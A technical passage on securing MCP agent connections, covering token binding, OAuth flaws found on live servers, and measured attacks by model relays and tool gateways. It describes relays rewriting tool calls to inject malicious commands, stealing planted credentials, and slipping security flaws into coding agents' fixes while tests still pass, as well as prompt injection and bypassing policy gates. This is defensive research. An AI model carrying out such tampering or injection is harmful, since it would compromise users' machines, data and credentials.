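This assumes the server enforces the binding. A server without DPoP support may ignore the extra field and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

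An attacker who can hold up live traffic could stop a harmless `get_customer` call, keep its token and fresh proof, and replace the body with a call that changes or deletes the record, if the token's permissions allow it. This works because the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, and MCP sends every tool call by the same method to the same address. On a conventional web service, where each operation often has its own address, the proof would at least limit the attacker to the operation the client had chosen. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP doesn't protect the body, and they require it to be used with HTTPS.

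A server can reject reused proofs by remembering each proof's unique number until the proof expires. If several machines answer at one address, they need a shared record of those numbers. That is awkward for MCP, whose July 2026 revision dropped sessions so that servers could spread work across machines without sharing state. A server can instead accept proofs for only a few seconds, or require each proof to include a value the server recently issued. Both measures shorten the time a thief has to reuse a proof, but neither guarantees that a proof works only once.

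The client also has to keep the private key secret, which it can do by storing the key in hardware or in protected storage that doesn't allow copying. Malware on the same machine might still use that storage to sign proofs while the agent is running, but it couldn't copy the key for later use.

### Mutual TLS and its cost

With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs the handshake with its private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how a login server can bind a token to that certificate. The tool server then checks that the client connected with the certificate the token is bound to. A thief who has the token but not the private key can't open a connection with that certificate.

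Binding a token to the client's TLS certificate is stronger than DPoP because the client proves it has the key as part of the same connection that protects the whole message, so an outsider can't take a proof from one request and attach it to another. But the protection ends where the TLS connection does. If a gateway handles TLS for the tool server, the gateway has to check the certificate and pass the result to the server, which must accept such results only from the gateway.

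The main drawback is having to manage the clients' certificates. Somebody has to issue one to every agent, replace it before it expires and revoke it when a laptop goes missing. A company with 500 agents and 30-day certificates has to renew about 6,000 certificates a year, or 17 a day, and any agent whose renewal fails stops working. Longer-lasting certificates need fewer renewals, but a stolen key remains useful for longer.

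Clients may use self-signed certificates, which removes the need for a certificate authority. But if the login server identifies clients by those certificates, someone must still register each new certificate with the server.

Client certificates are often practical for a company's own agents and tool servers, because software in a data centre can renew them automatically and the company may already run a private certificate authority. The benefit is large if the tools can move money or read customer records. A public tool server with thousands of unknown users would have to get a certificate onto each of their machines. DPoP suits it better, since each client creates its own key and nobody has to issue certificates.

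A client using mutual TLS still has to check the server. If a false DNS answer leads the sales agent to an attacker's machine, that machine can ask for the client's certificate and accept whatever it receives. A client that doesn't check the server will then send the token and the query. The attacker can't use the token at the real server, and can't pass on the client's signature either, because the signature covers the handshake with the attacker's machine. But the attacker can still read the query and return a record with a false email address for Dana Ruiz.

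### What MCP requires

The current revision requires three of these measures, at least in part:

| Measure | Client | Tool server | Login server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token restricted to one server | Must name the server in its requests | Must refuse tokens meant for others | May lack support |
| Issuer check | Must compare the issuer if the response includes one | No role | Should include its issuer |
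| PKCE | Must use it, and must refuse login servers that don't advertise it | No role | Must support it |
| DPoP | Not in the core specification | Not in the core specification | Not in the core specification |
| Certificate-bound tokens | Not in the core specification | Not in the core specification | Not in the core specification |

An agent can therefore follow every login rule in MCP and still use a token that works for anyone who copies it. The maintainers intend to change this, and their roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, includes finishing a DPoP specification and getting developers to adopt it. The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers do not firmly commit in the roadmap to including DPoP.

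### What researchers found on live servers

In May 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* reported how MCP servers on the public internet handled logins. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

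| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

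The OAuth measures above can't help the roughly 70% of servers that don't use OAuth. In Padilla's smaller July scan, that share was 91.8%. Fixed keys are a particular concern on an insecure network because they often have no expiry date, so a thief can use one until somebody replaces it.

The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth logins. They considered only servers that let new clients register automatically, and after removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, they had 119 left. All 119 had at least one flaw:

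| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 | 95.8% |
| PKCE is optional, or the login server accepts its weak form | 81 | 68.1% |
| The approval page doesn't show the callback address | 72 | 60.5% |
| The login server accepts a callback address that the client didn't register | 28 | 23.5% |
| The login server accepts client identities that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
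| PKCE is missing when the tool server logs in to another service for the user | 12 | 10.1% |
| An attacker can alter a callback address hidden in that second login | 7 | 5.9% |
| A code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| The value that protects against forged logins is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

The study reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts by type add up to 335. More importantly, the 119 servers are only about 5% of those with OAuth, and they aren't a random sample. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. The results show that these flaws are common among servers with open registration, but not that nearly all MCP logins are broken.

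The most common flaw lets an attacker steal access without attacking the network connection. The attacker registers a client whose callback address is on their own domain and sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approves, the login server sends the authorization code to the attacker. Every certificate is valid, and PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login and created the verifier. The optional PKCE in the table's second row creates a similar opening, because an attacker who writes the link can leave out the challenge even if honest clients always include one.

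The researchers recommend replacing open registration with the public documents that clients can use to identify themselves. Each document lists the client's permitted callback addresses, so an attacker can't use a known client's name and have the code sent to another domain. But the document can't show which program is listening on a port of the user's machine. According to Model Context Protocol, a malicious local program could present a legitimate client's document and receive the code, while the approval page shows the legitimate client's name.

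Operators who keep automatic registration can test it by trying to register a client with a callback address on an unrelated domain, and by requesting a login without PKCE. Both attempts should fail. Refusing unknown callback addresses also shuts out cloud-hosted agents that the operator hasn't approved yet, so a public tool server needs a way for agent developers to request approval.

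## Relays that decrypt the traffic with permission

If an agent's owner sends its messages through a relay that decrypts them to do its work, the relay can read and rewrite them, even when the agent checks every certificate and binds its token to a key. The client connects to the relay deliberately, so no TLS setting on the client will remove the relay's access.

### Two TLS connections on one path

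Suppose the sales agent reaches its language model through a relay at `relay.example.net`:

```text
agent  <-- TLS -->  relay.example.net  <-- TLS -->  model provider
                    plain text here
```

The agent's settings contain the relay's address, so the agent expects a certificate for `relay.example.net` and gets a valid one. TLS would expose a change made on either connection, but it doesn't protect the message while the relay handles it between the two.

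*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) explains that certificate pinning and mutual TLS can confirm that the agent has reached the relay its owner chose, but not that the relay delivers what the model produced.

Relays can also form chains. The same article describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through the routing service OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change all the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

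### Model relays and tool gateways

A relay can sit on either side of an agent, and its position determines what it can do:

| | Model relay | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Between the agent and the model's provider | Between the agent and its tool servers |
| What it can read | The model's whole context, including tool results, and every tool call the model produces | Calls to the servers behind it, their results and usually the access tokens |
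| What it can change | Any tool call before the agent carries it out | Calls on their way to a server, and results on their way back |

A model relay can misuse a tool connection that doesn't pass through it. If the relay changes customer number 4417 to another number in the model's answer, the agent makes the wrong call over a secure TLS connection with a valid token. The relay can also read tool results, such as Dana Ruiz's record, because the agent sends them to the model as context. It doesn't normally receive the customer server's access token, which the client adds after the model has chosen the call, but it does receive any password in a file that the agent passes to the model.

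All the field measurements below concern model relays. Many of the same tricks would work on a tool gateway, but the measured rates are weak evidence about the gateways that companies run in front of their own tools.

### Why people use them

A model relay gives a developer one key and one address for many models. It can switch to another provider when one fails, spread requests over several accounts and find a lower price. For some users it is also the only practical way to reach a model that its provider doesn't sell in their country.

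Relays have spread because of these advantages. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have downloaded LiteLLM, the leading open-source relay, more than 240 million times as a ready-made container. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 60 applications that use OpenRouter most. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own key. Those 23 could use a relay of the user's choosing, but the figures don't show how many people use one.

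Companies may also run a tool gateway to control which agent can call which tool, limit how often, and keep one log of every call. The gateway can hold the tool servers' credentials so that they never reach employees' laptops, and check certificates the same way for every agent. Kale argues that gateways matter more since the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, because a check at the start of a session no longer covers the calls that follow.

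Running the relay yourself removes the outside operator but puts many valuable keys in one program. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole credentials from the machines that installed them. In August, LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-84377, a flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. They had released fixed versions earlier that month.

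### What live relays did

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 model relays for *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026. They bought access to 28 on Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a sandboxed coding agent to each relay, carried out every tool call the relay returned, and monitored the machine's files, processes and network traffic. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

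They also planted bait in the traffic, including the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet and AWS (Amazon's cloud service) credentials that would reveal any later use.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used the planted AWS credentials afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

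The nine injecting relays make up 2.1% of the sample. Only one of them was among the 28 paid relays, so the true rate for paid services could be between about 0.1% and 18%. That range is too wide to tell whether paid relays are safer.

Liu and colleagues' counts are probably too low for the relays they tested. Two of the nine relays that altered calls did so only under certain conditions, and other relays may have had conditions that the test never met. A relay that stored secrets without using them would also have gone undetected. But most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces, and it left out relays that serve large companies or admit customers only by invitation. The 2% rate therefore applies to a cheap and loosely run part of the market.

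An honest relay can still forward traffic to a less trustworthy one. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys in groups that relay operators use, and strangers used it to process 100 million tokens. The researchers then set up badly secured relays as decoys. Other people's relay chains began to include these decoys, which handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent carried out tool calls without asking the user, so a malicious relay could have run commands on the user's machine immediately.

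A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and set-up requests and found no confirmed cases of injected code. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of relays inject code, a sample of 20 would contain none that do about 65% of the time. The relays in the later study also had English websites and took cards or PayPal, and the requests contained no bait.

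Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In their first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. None did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. The relays might have added their own instructions to each request or inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which.

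### What an altered tool call can do

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues measured the damage a relay can do by running their own. It changed one part of the model's response that the agent would act on, such as a file edit. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

To test the attack on realistic programming work, the researchers used bug reports for Django, a Python web framework, from the SWE-bench collection. The relay added a security flaw to the model's fix for each bug. The researchers then ran the public tests a developer would normally run, along with a security test the developer wouldn't see. They repeated the experiment on APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

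| Result | Unaltered | Altered by the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Django: passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% |
| Django: failed the hidden security test | 10.5% | 69.0% |
| APPS: passed the public tests | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| APPS: failed the hidden security test, among solutions that passed the public ones | 0% | 99.7% |

The APPS result is the clearer of the two, since nearly every solution that looked correct was insecure. Public tests check whether a program works, so a program still passes them after a change that doesn't affect its normal behaviour.

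Luo and colleagues summarise the Django result as a 69.0% success rate "with public tests still passing". This overstates the result, because only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed the public tests. The share that passed and was also insecure must therefore lie between 20.7% and 51.7%. The sample is also small, at 12 bug reports tried with five models.

In one experiment with the real Claude Code program, the model wrote a correct fix, but the relay changed a single line so that Django no longer neutralised untrusted text before showing it on a page. Claude Code applied the edit, every test passed, and the agent told the user that it had verified the fix. A careful reviewer could have caught the altered line in the code, but someone who relied on the tests would have missed it.

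The effect also appears outside programming. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the altered calls redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. The rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Prompt injection, in which the attacker tries to persuade the model to misbehave, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because a relay doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. For the same reason, training a model to resist manipulation does little against a relay that changes the model's answer afterwards.

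Fu and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026 when they tested four coding agents with 400 malicious changes: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added defences, none of the agents stopped any of the changes, not even crude ones that replaced the model's whole response.

### What the client can do alone

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that an agent's owner can install without anyone else's help. A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A local log records what the relay returned, which helps after an incident but doesn't prevent one.

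| Type of change | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| A command replaced with the attacker's | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged |
| A package replaced with a look-alike | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged |
| A change made only under certain conditions | Not measured | 50.9% flagged |
| Harmless calls blocked or flagged | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The gate's perfect score comes from 1,000 attack samples that the researchers generated themselves. When they assumed an attacker who knew about the gate, the attacker got past it every time. The gate is still worth having, since many attackers will go for easier victims. But it needs both lists, because a gate that checks only domains will accept a look-alike package from the usual download site.

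Screening appears even less effective when false alarms must be kept rare. When Liu and colleagues capped the false-alarm rate at 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the look-alike packages. The best filter that Luo and colleagues tested on their altered code caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django.

Neither defence would protect the sales agent much, because a changed customer number looks like any other customer number. A user who has to approve the final form of a call might notice the change, which is a good reason not to let an agent run unattended through a relay that its owner doesn't trust.

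The gate must also fail closed, blocking any call it can't check. In Claude Code, an owner can add such a gate as a hook, a program that runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code doesn't treat this as a refusal, and in a session without approval prompts the call goes ahead. The owner should have the hook refuse anything it can't interpret, and test it with a command it should block.

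The simplest precaution is to connect directly to the model's provider whenever the relay offers nothing the user needs.

### Remedies that need other people's help

The client's basic problem is that it can't tell who wrote a well-formed tool call it receives. Three proposals address this with cryptography. Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, and *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP.

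| | sign-c | AEGIS | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Agent to model | Agent to model | Client to tool server |
| What it signs or attests | The tool calls the model produced | The code that handles plain text on the relay | Each MCP message, and what a server may do |
| Who must take part | The model's provider and the user | The relay's operator and the user | Tool servers, clients and certificate authorities |
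| Median added time | 3.0 ms per model call | 5.7 ms per small request | 8.3 ms for a first message, then 2.4 ms |

A model usually takes at least a second to answer, so none of these delays would stop anyone from adopting the measures. The harder problem is getting the necessary people to take part.

### sign-c: a signature from the model's provider

A signature over the provider's whole response would fail too often, because honest relays reformat messages. They may reorder fields or change the spacing. The provider therefore signs only the parts that determine what the agent does:

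1. The user installs a small local program, the shim, which already has the provider's public key and a rule that this provider signs its responses.
2. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the relay. The provider checks that signature before the model runs.
3. The model produces its answer. A program at the provider extracts the tool calls, in order, with their ids, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
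4. It hashes this extract, signs the hash together with details of the request, and attaches the signature to the response.
5. The relay passes the response on.
6. The shim makes the same extract from what it received. If the signature is missing or doesn't match, the agent never sees the call.

In symbols, the provider signs

> *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent will carry out, *κ* puts each into a standard form, and *H* is a hash. The session and turn stop a relay from delivering an old answer again.

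For the sales agent, the standard form of the response would contain:

```text
call 1:   toolu_01, get_customer, {"customer_id": "4417"}
stopped:  tool_use
```

If the relay adds spaces or swaps the order of the fields, the standard form stays the same and the signature still matches. But if it changes 4417 to 4418, the hash changes and the shim rejects the call. The relay can't delete the signature either, because the shim requires one. Email providers use a similar method, called DKIM, to sign messages that pass through other people's mail servers.

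In the researchers' tests, sign-c rejected every altered response. It also accepted all 694 genuine responses in one test, so its true false-rejection rate is probably below about 0.4%. The test covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not relays that convert one provider's format into another's or reassemble a streamed answer. Those conversions are common, so the rate on a busy commercial relay could be higher.

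The signature covers tool calls but not the model's ordinary text, so an agent that runs code straight from that text would need one that covers the text too. A valid signature proves only that the model produced the call, so it doesn't help if a forged web page or customer record has misled the model. Secrets in the request need separate protection, because the relay reads them before the provider signs anything. Luo and colleagues offer optional encryption that hides the message but leaves the model's name readable so that the relay can route the request.

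The shim's key must reach the user by a route that the relay's operator doesn't control. An operator who also supplies the software can include a false key with it.

The biggest obstacle is that providers have to do the signing. In their tests, Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves on an open-source relay. Liu and colleagues had found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and no deployed way to sign them in MCP. A provider would need one key pair and about two milliseconds per response, which seems a small burden for a company whose customers let its models run commands.

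### AEGIS: a relay sealed in attested hardware

AEGIS needs nothing from the model's provider. It moves the part of the relay that handles plain text into an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's own operator can't read or alter. Before sending anything, the user's software checks which program is running there:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program, signs a description of how to build it, and records that description in a public log.
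2. The user, or somebody the user trusts, reviews the code and builds it. The build produces a measurement, a hash that identifies this exact program, which the user's software stores.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's machine sends the enclave a fresh random number.
4. The enclave returns an attestation, a statement signed with keys that lead back to the hardware's maker. It contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
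5. The user's program checks all three. It sends the request only if they match.
6. The enclave passes the request unchanged to a provider on a list built into its code, and returns the answer unchanged.

The certificate's hash in step 4 ensures that the user's TLS connection ends inside the enclave. Without the hash, the operator could show the user a genuine attestation and still receive the traffic on an ordinary machine.

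The rest of the relay stays outside, where the operator still checks customers' keys, chooses which provider account to use and sends bills. The operator learns only details such as the number of tokens and the time each request took. Xie and colleagues tested the relay attacks that Liu and colleagues had described, including the theft of secrets, and all failed.

An ordinary relay with the same code took 3.7 ms, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 of the 5.7 ms. Large messages take longer because every byte has to cross into the enclave. The delay was 52 ms for a megabyte and 183 ms for four. Opening a session took another 12 ms.

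An attestation shows which program is running, but somebody must still judge whether that program can be trusted. Xie and colleagues kept theirs to 851 lines so that a user could have it reviewed. They tested this by planting ten faults in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The result is encouraging, but a malicious operator would probably hide a fault better than researchers measuring detection.

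AEGIS also hides only the contents of messages, so the operator still sees their sizes and timing. The operator can learn from these more easily than a stranger on the network, because it can collect examples to train a classifier. Flaws in the hardware could expose the plaintext, and an attacker with a false certificate could impersonate the provider to the enclave.

This protection ends when the traffic reaches the next machine. OpenRouter, one of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to, is itself a relay that reads what passes through it. A chain of relays would need an enclave at every step, which their prototype doesn't support.

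AEGIS also lacks some of the functions that people use relays for. The enclave doesn't convert between providers' formats, remove personal data or record what employees asked. A company could add those functions to the enclave, but users would then have much more code to review. The design suits people who buy access from a stranger better than a company that wants to inspect its own agents' traffic.

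### AttestMCP: authentication inside MCP messages

Sign-c and AEGIS protect the path to the model. AttestMCP adds authentication to the messages between a client and a tool server:

1. A certificate authority checks who runs a server and signs a certificate that lists what the server may do, such as offer tools.
2. Each message carries the server's identity, the time, a random number and a keyed checksum, or HMAC.
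3. The receiver recomputes the checksum. It rejects a message that has changed, is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a random number.
4. The client asks the user before it passes data from one server to another, and marks any text that a server wants to send to the model.
5. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client remembers this and warns the user if they later disappear.

In principle, the HMAC would let a client detect changes that a tool gateway makes to messages, which TLS can't do. But an HMAC needs a key that both ends share and the gateway doesn't know, and Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how the two ends agree on one. If the two ends agree on the key through a gateway that decrypts their messages, the gateway may be able to learn it and forge the HMAC. A public-key signature would avoid this. The design would also need a standard form for the JSON, like the one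 in sign-c, or a gateway that only reformats the JSON could make the check fail.

Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP cut the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. None of that fall measures protection against a network attacker or a dishonest gateway. Their attacker controls one of the agent's tool servers, or plants text in a document that a server retrieves:

| Attack | Without AttestMCP | With AttestMCP |
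|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Malicious tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A server sending its own prompts to the model | 67.2% | 11.3% |

The malicious tool results in this experiment came from the server's side, not from tampering in transit. A hostile server with valid credentials can put a correct checksum on a false record. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the two largest improvements to the prompts in step 4 and the marking of servers' text. They assumed that users read those prompts carefully, which many people won't do.

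Only step 5 is meant to counter an intermediary that strips the credentials, and the paper doesn't test it. The step warns rather than refuses, and it can't help on the first connection. Researchers could measure the network protection by placing a gateway that alters messages and removes checksums between a client and an honest server, then counting how many changes the client accepts.

Adoption would also be difficult. Maloyan and Namiot want the companies behind agents and code editors to run the certificate authorities and recognise each other's certificates. Until most servers have certificates, clients will have to accept servers without them, and users will learn to ignore warnings about missing certificates.

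### Headers that gateways can read without the message

The July 2026 revision of MCP made tool gateways easier to run by letting them read the method and the tool's name from the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers.

A server can ask for more. In its list of tools, it can mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, and every client must then copy that parameter's value into a header as well. If the customer server marked a parameter called `region`, a call would include:

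```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_customer
Mcp-Param-Region: eu-west
```

A gateway can use these header lines to send the call to a European data centre, count how often each agent uses a tool or block certain tools. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, all the major load balancers can already route by header, as can many firewalls and monitoring products. Companies can therefore control tool calls with equipment they own.

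The price is that every request now contains the same information twice. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, written at the security company Akamai shortly before the release, warn that an attacker can make the two copies disagree. Suppose a gateway allows `get_customer` and blocks `delete_customer`:

```text
Header:   Mcp-Name: get_customer         the gateway allows the request
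Body:     "name": "delete_customer"      the server acts on this
```

The attacker here is a client that is allowed to use the gateway but tries to do something the gateway forbids. A server that compares the header with the body, as MCP requires, refuses the mismatched request with status 400 and error code -32020. The gateway's rule therefore stops this attack only if the server behind it makes that check. An operator can test this by sending a request through the gateway that names different harmless tools in the header and the body.

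A gateway that renames tools, for example to tell two servers' `search` functions apart, must change both copies of the tool's name, or a correctly implemented server will reject its requests.

Even matching headers can be unsafe to trust, because their values come from the tool call, and a forged record may have influenced the model that wrote them. If a header contains a customer's account number, the server still has to check that the user is allowed to see that account. MCP's rules forbid gateways and servers from relying on such a value alone for security decisions.

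Zavodchik and colleagues also warn that if a developer marks a parameter that contains an API key or personal data, every client will copy it into a header. A gateway that decrypts the traffic could already read the same value in the body, so the header gives it no new access. The risk is that many systems routinely write headers to logs and monitoring tools, where far more people can read them and where they may stay for years. Some values will look scrambled because clients encode unusual characters in Base64, but anyone can easily decode them.

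The server's developer marks the parameter, but the data may belong to the agent's user, who never sees the header. Before the first call, a client could show the user which parameters the server has marked. A gateway's operator can keep all `Mcp-Param` headers out of the logs except the few needed for routing.
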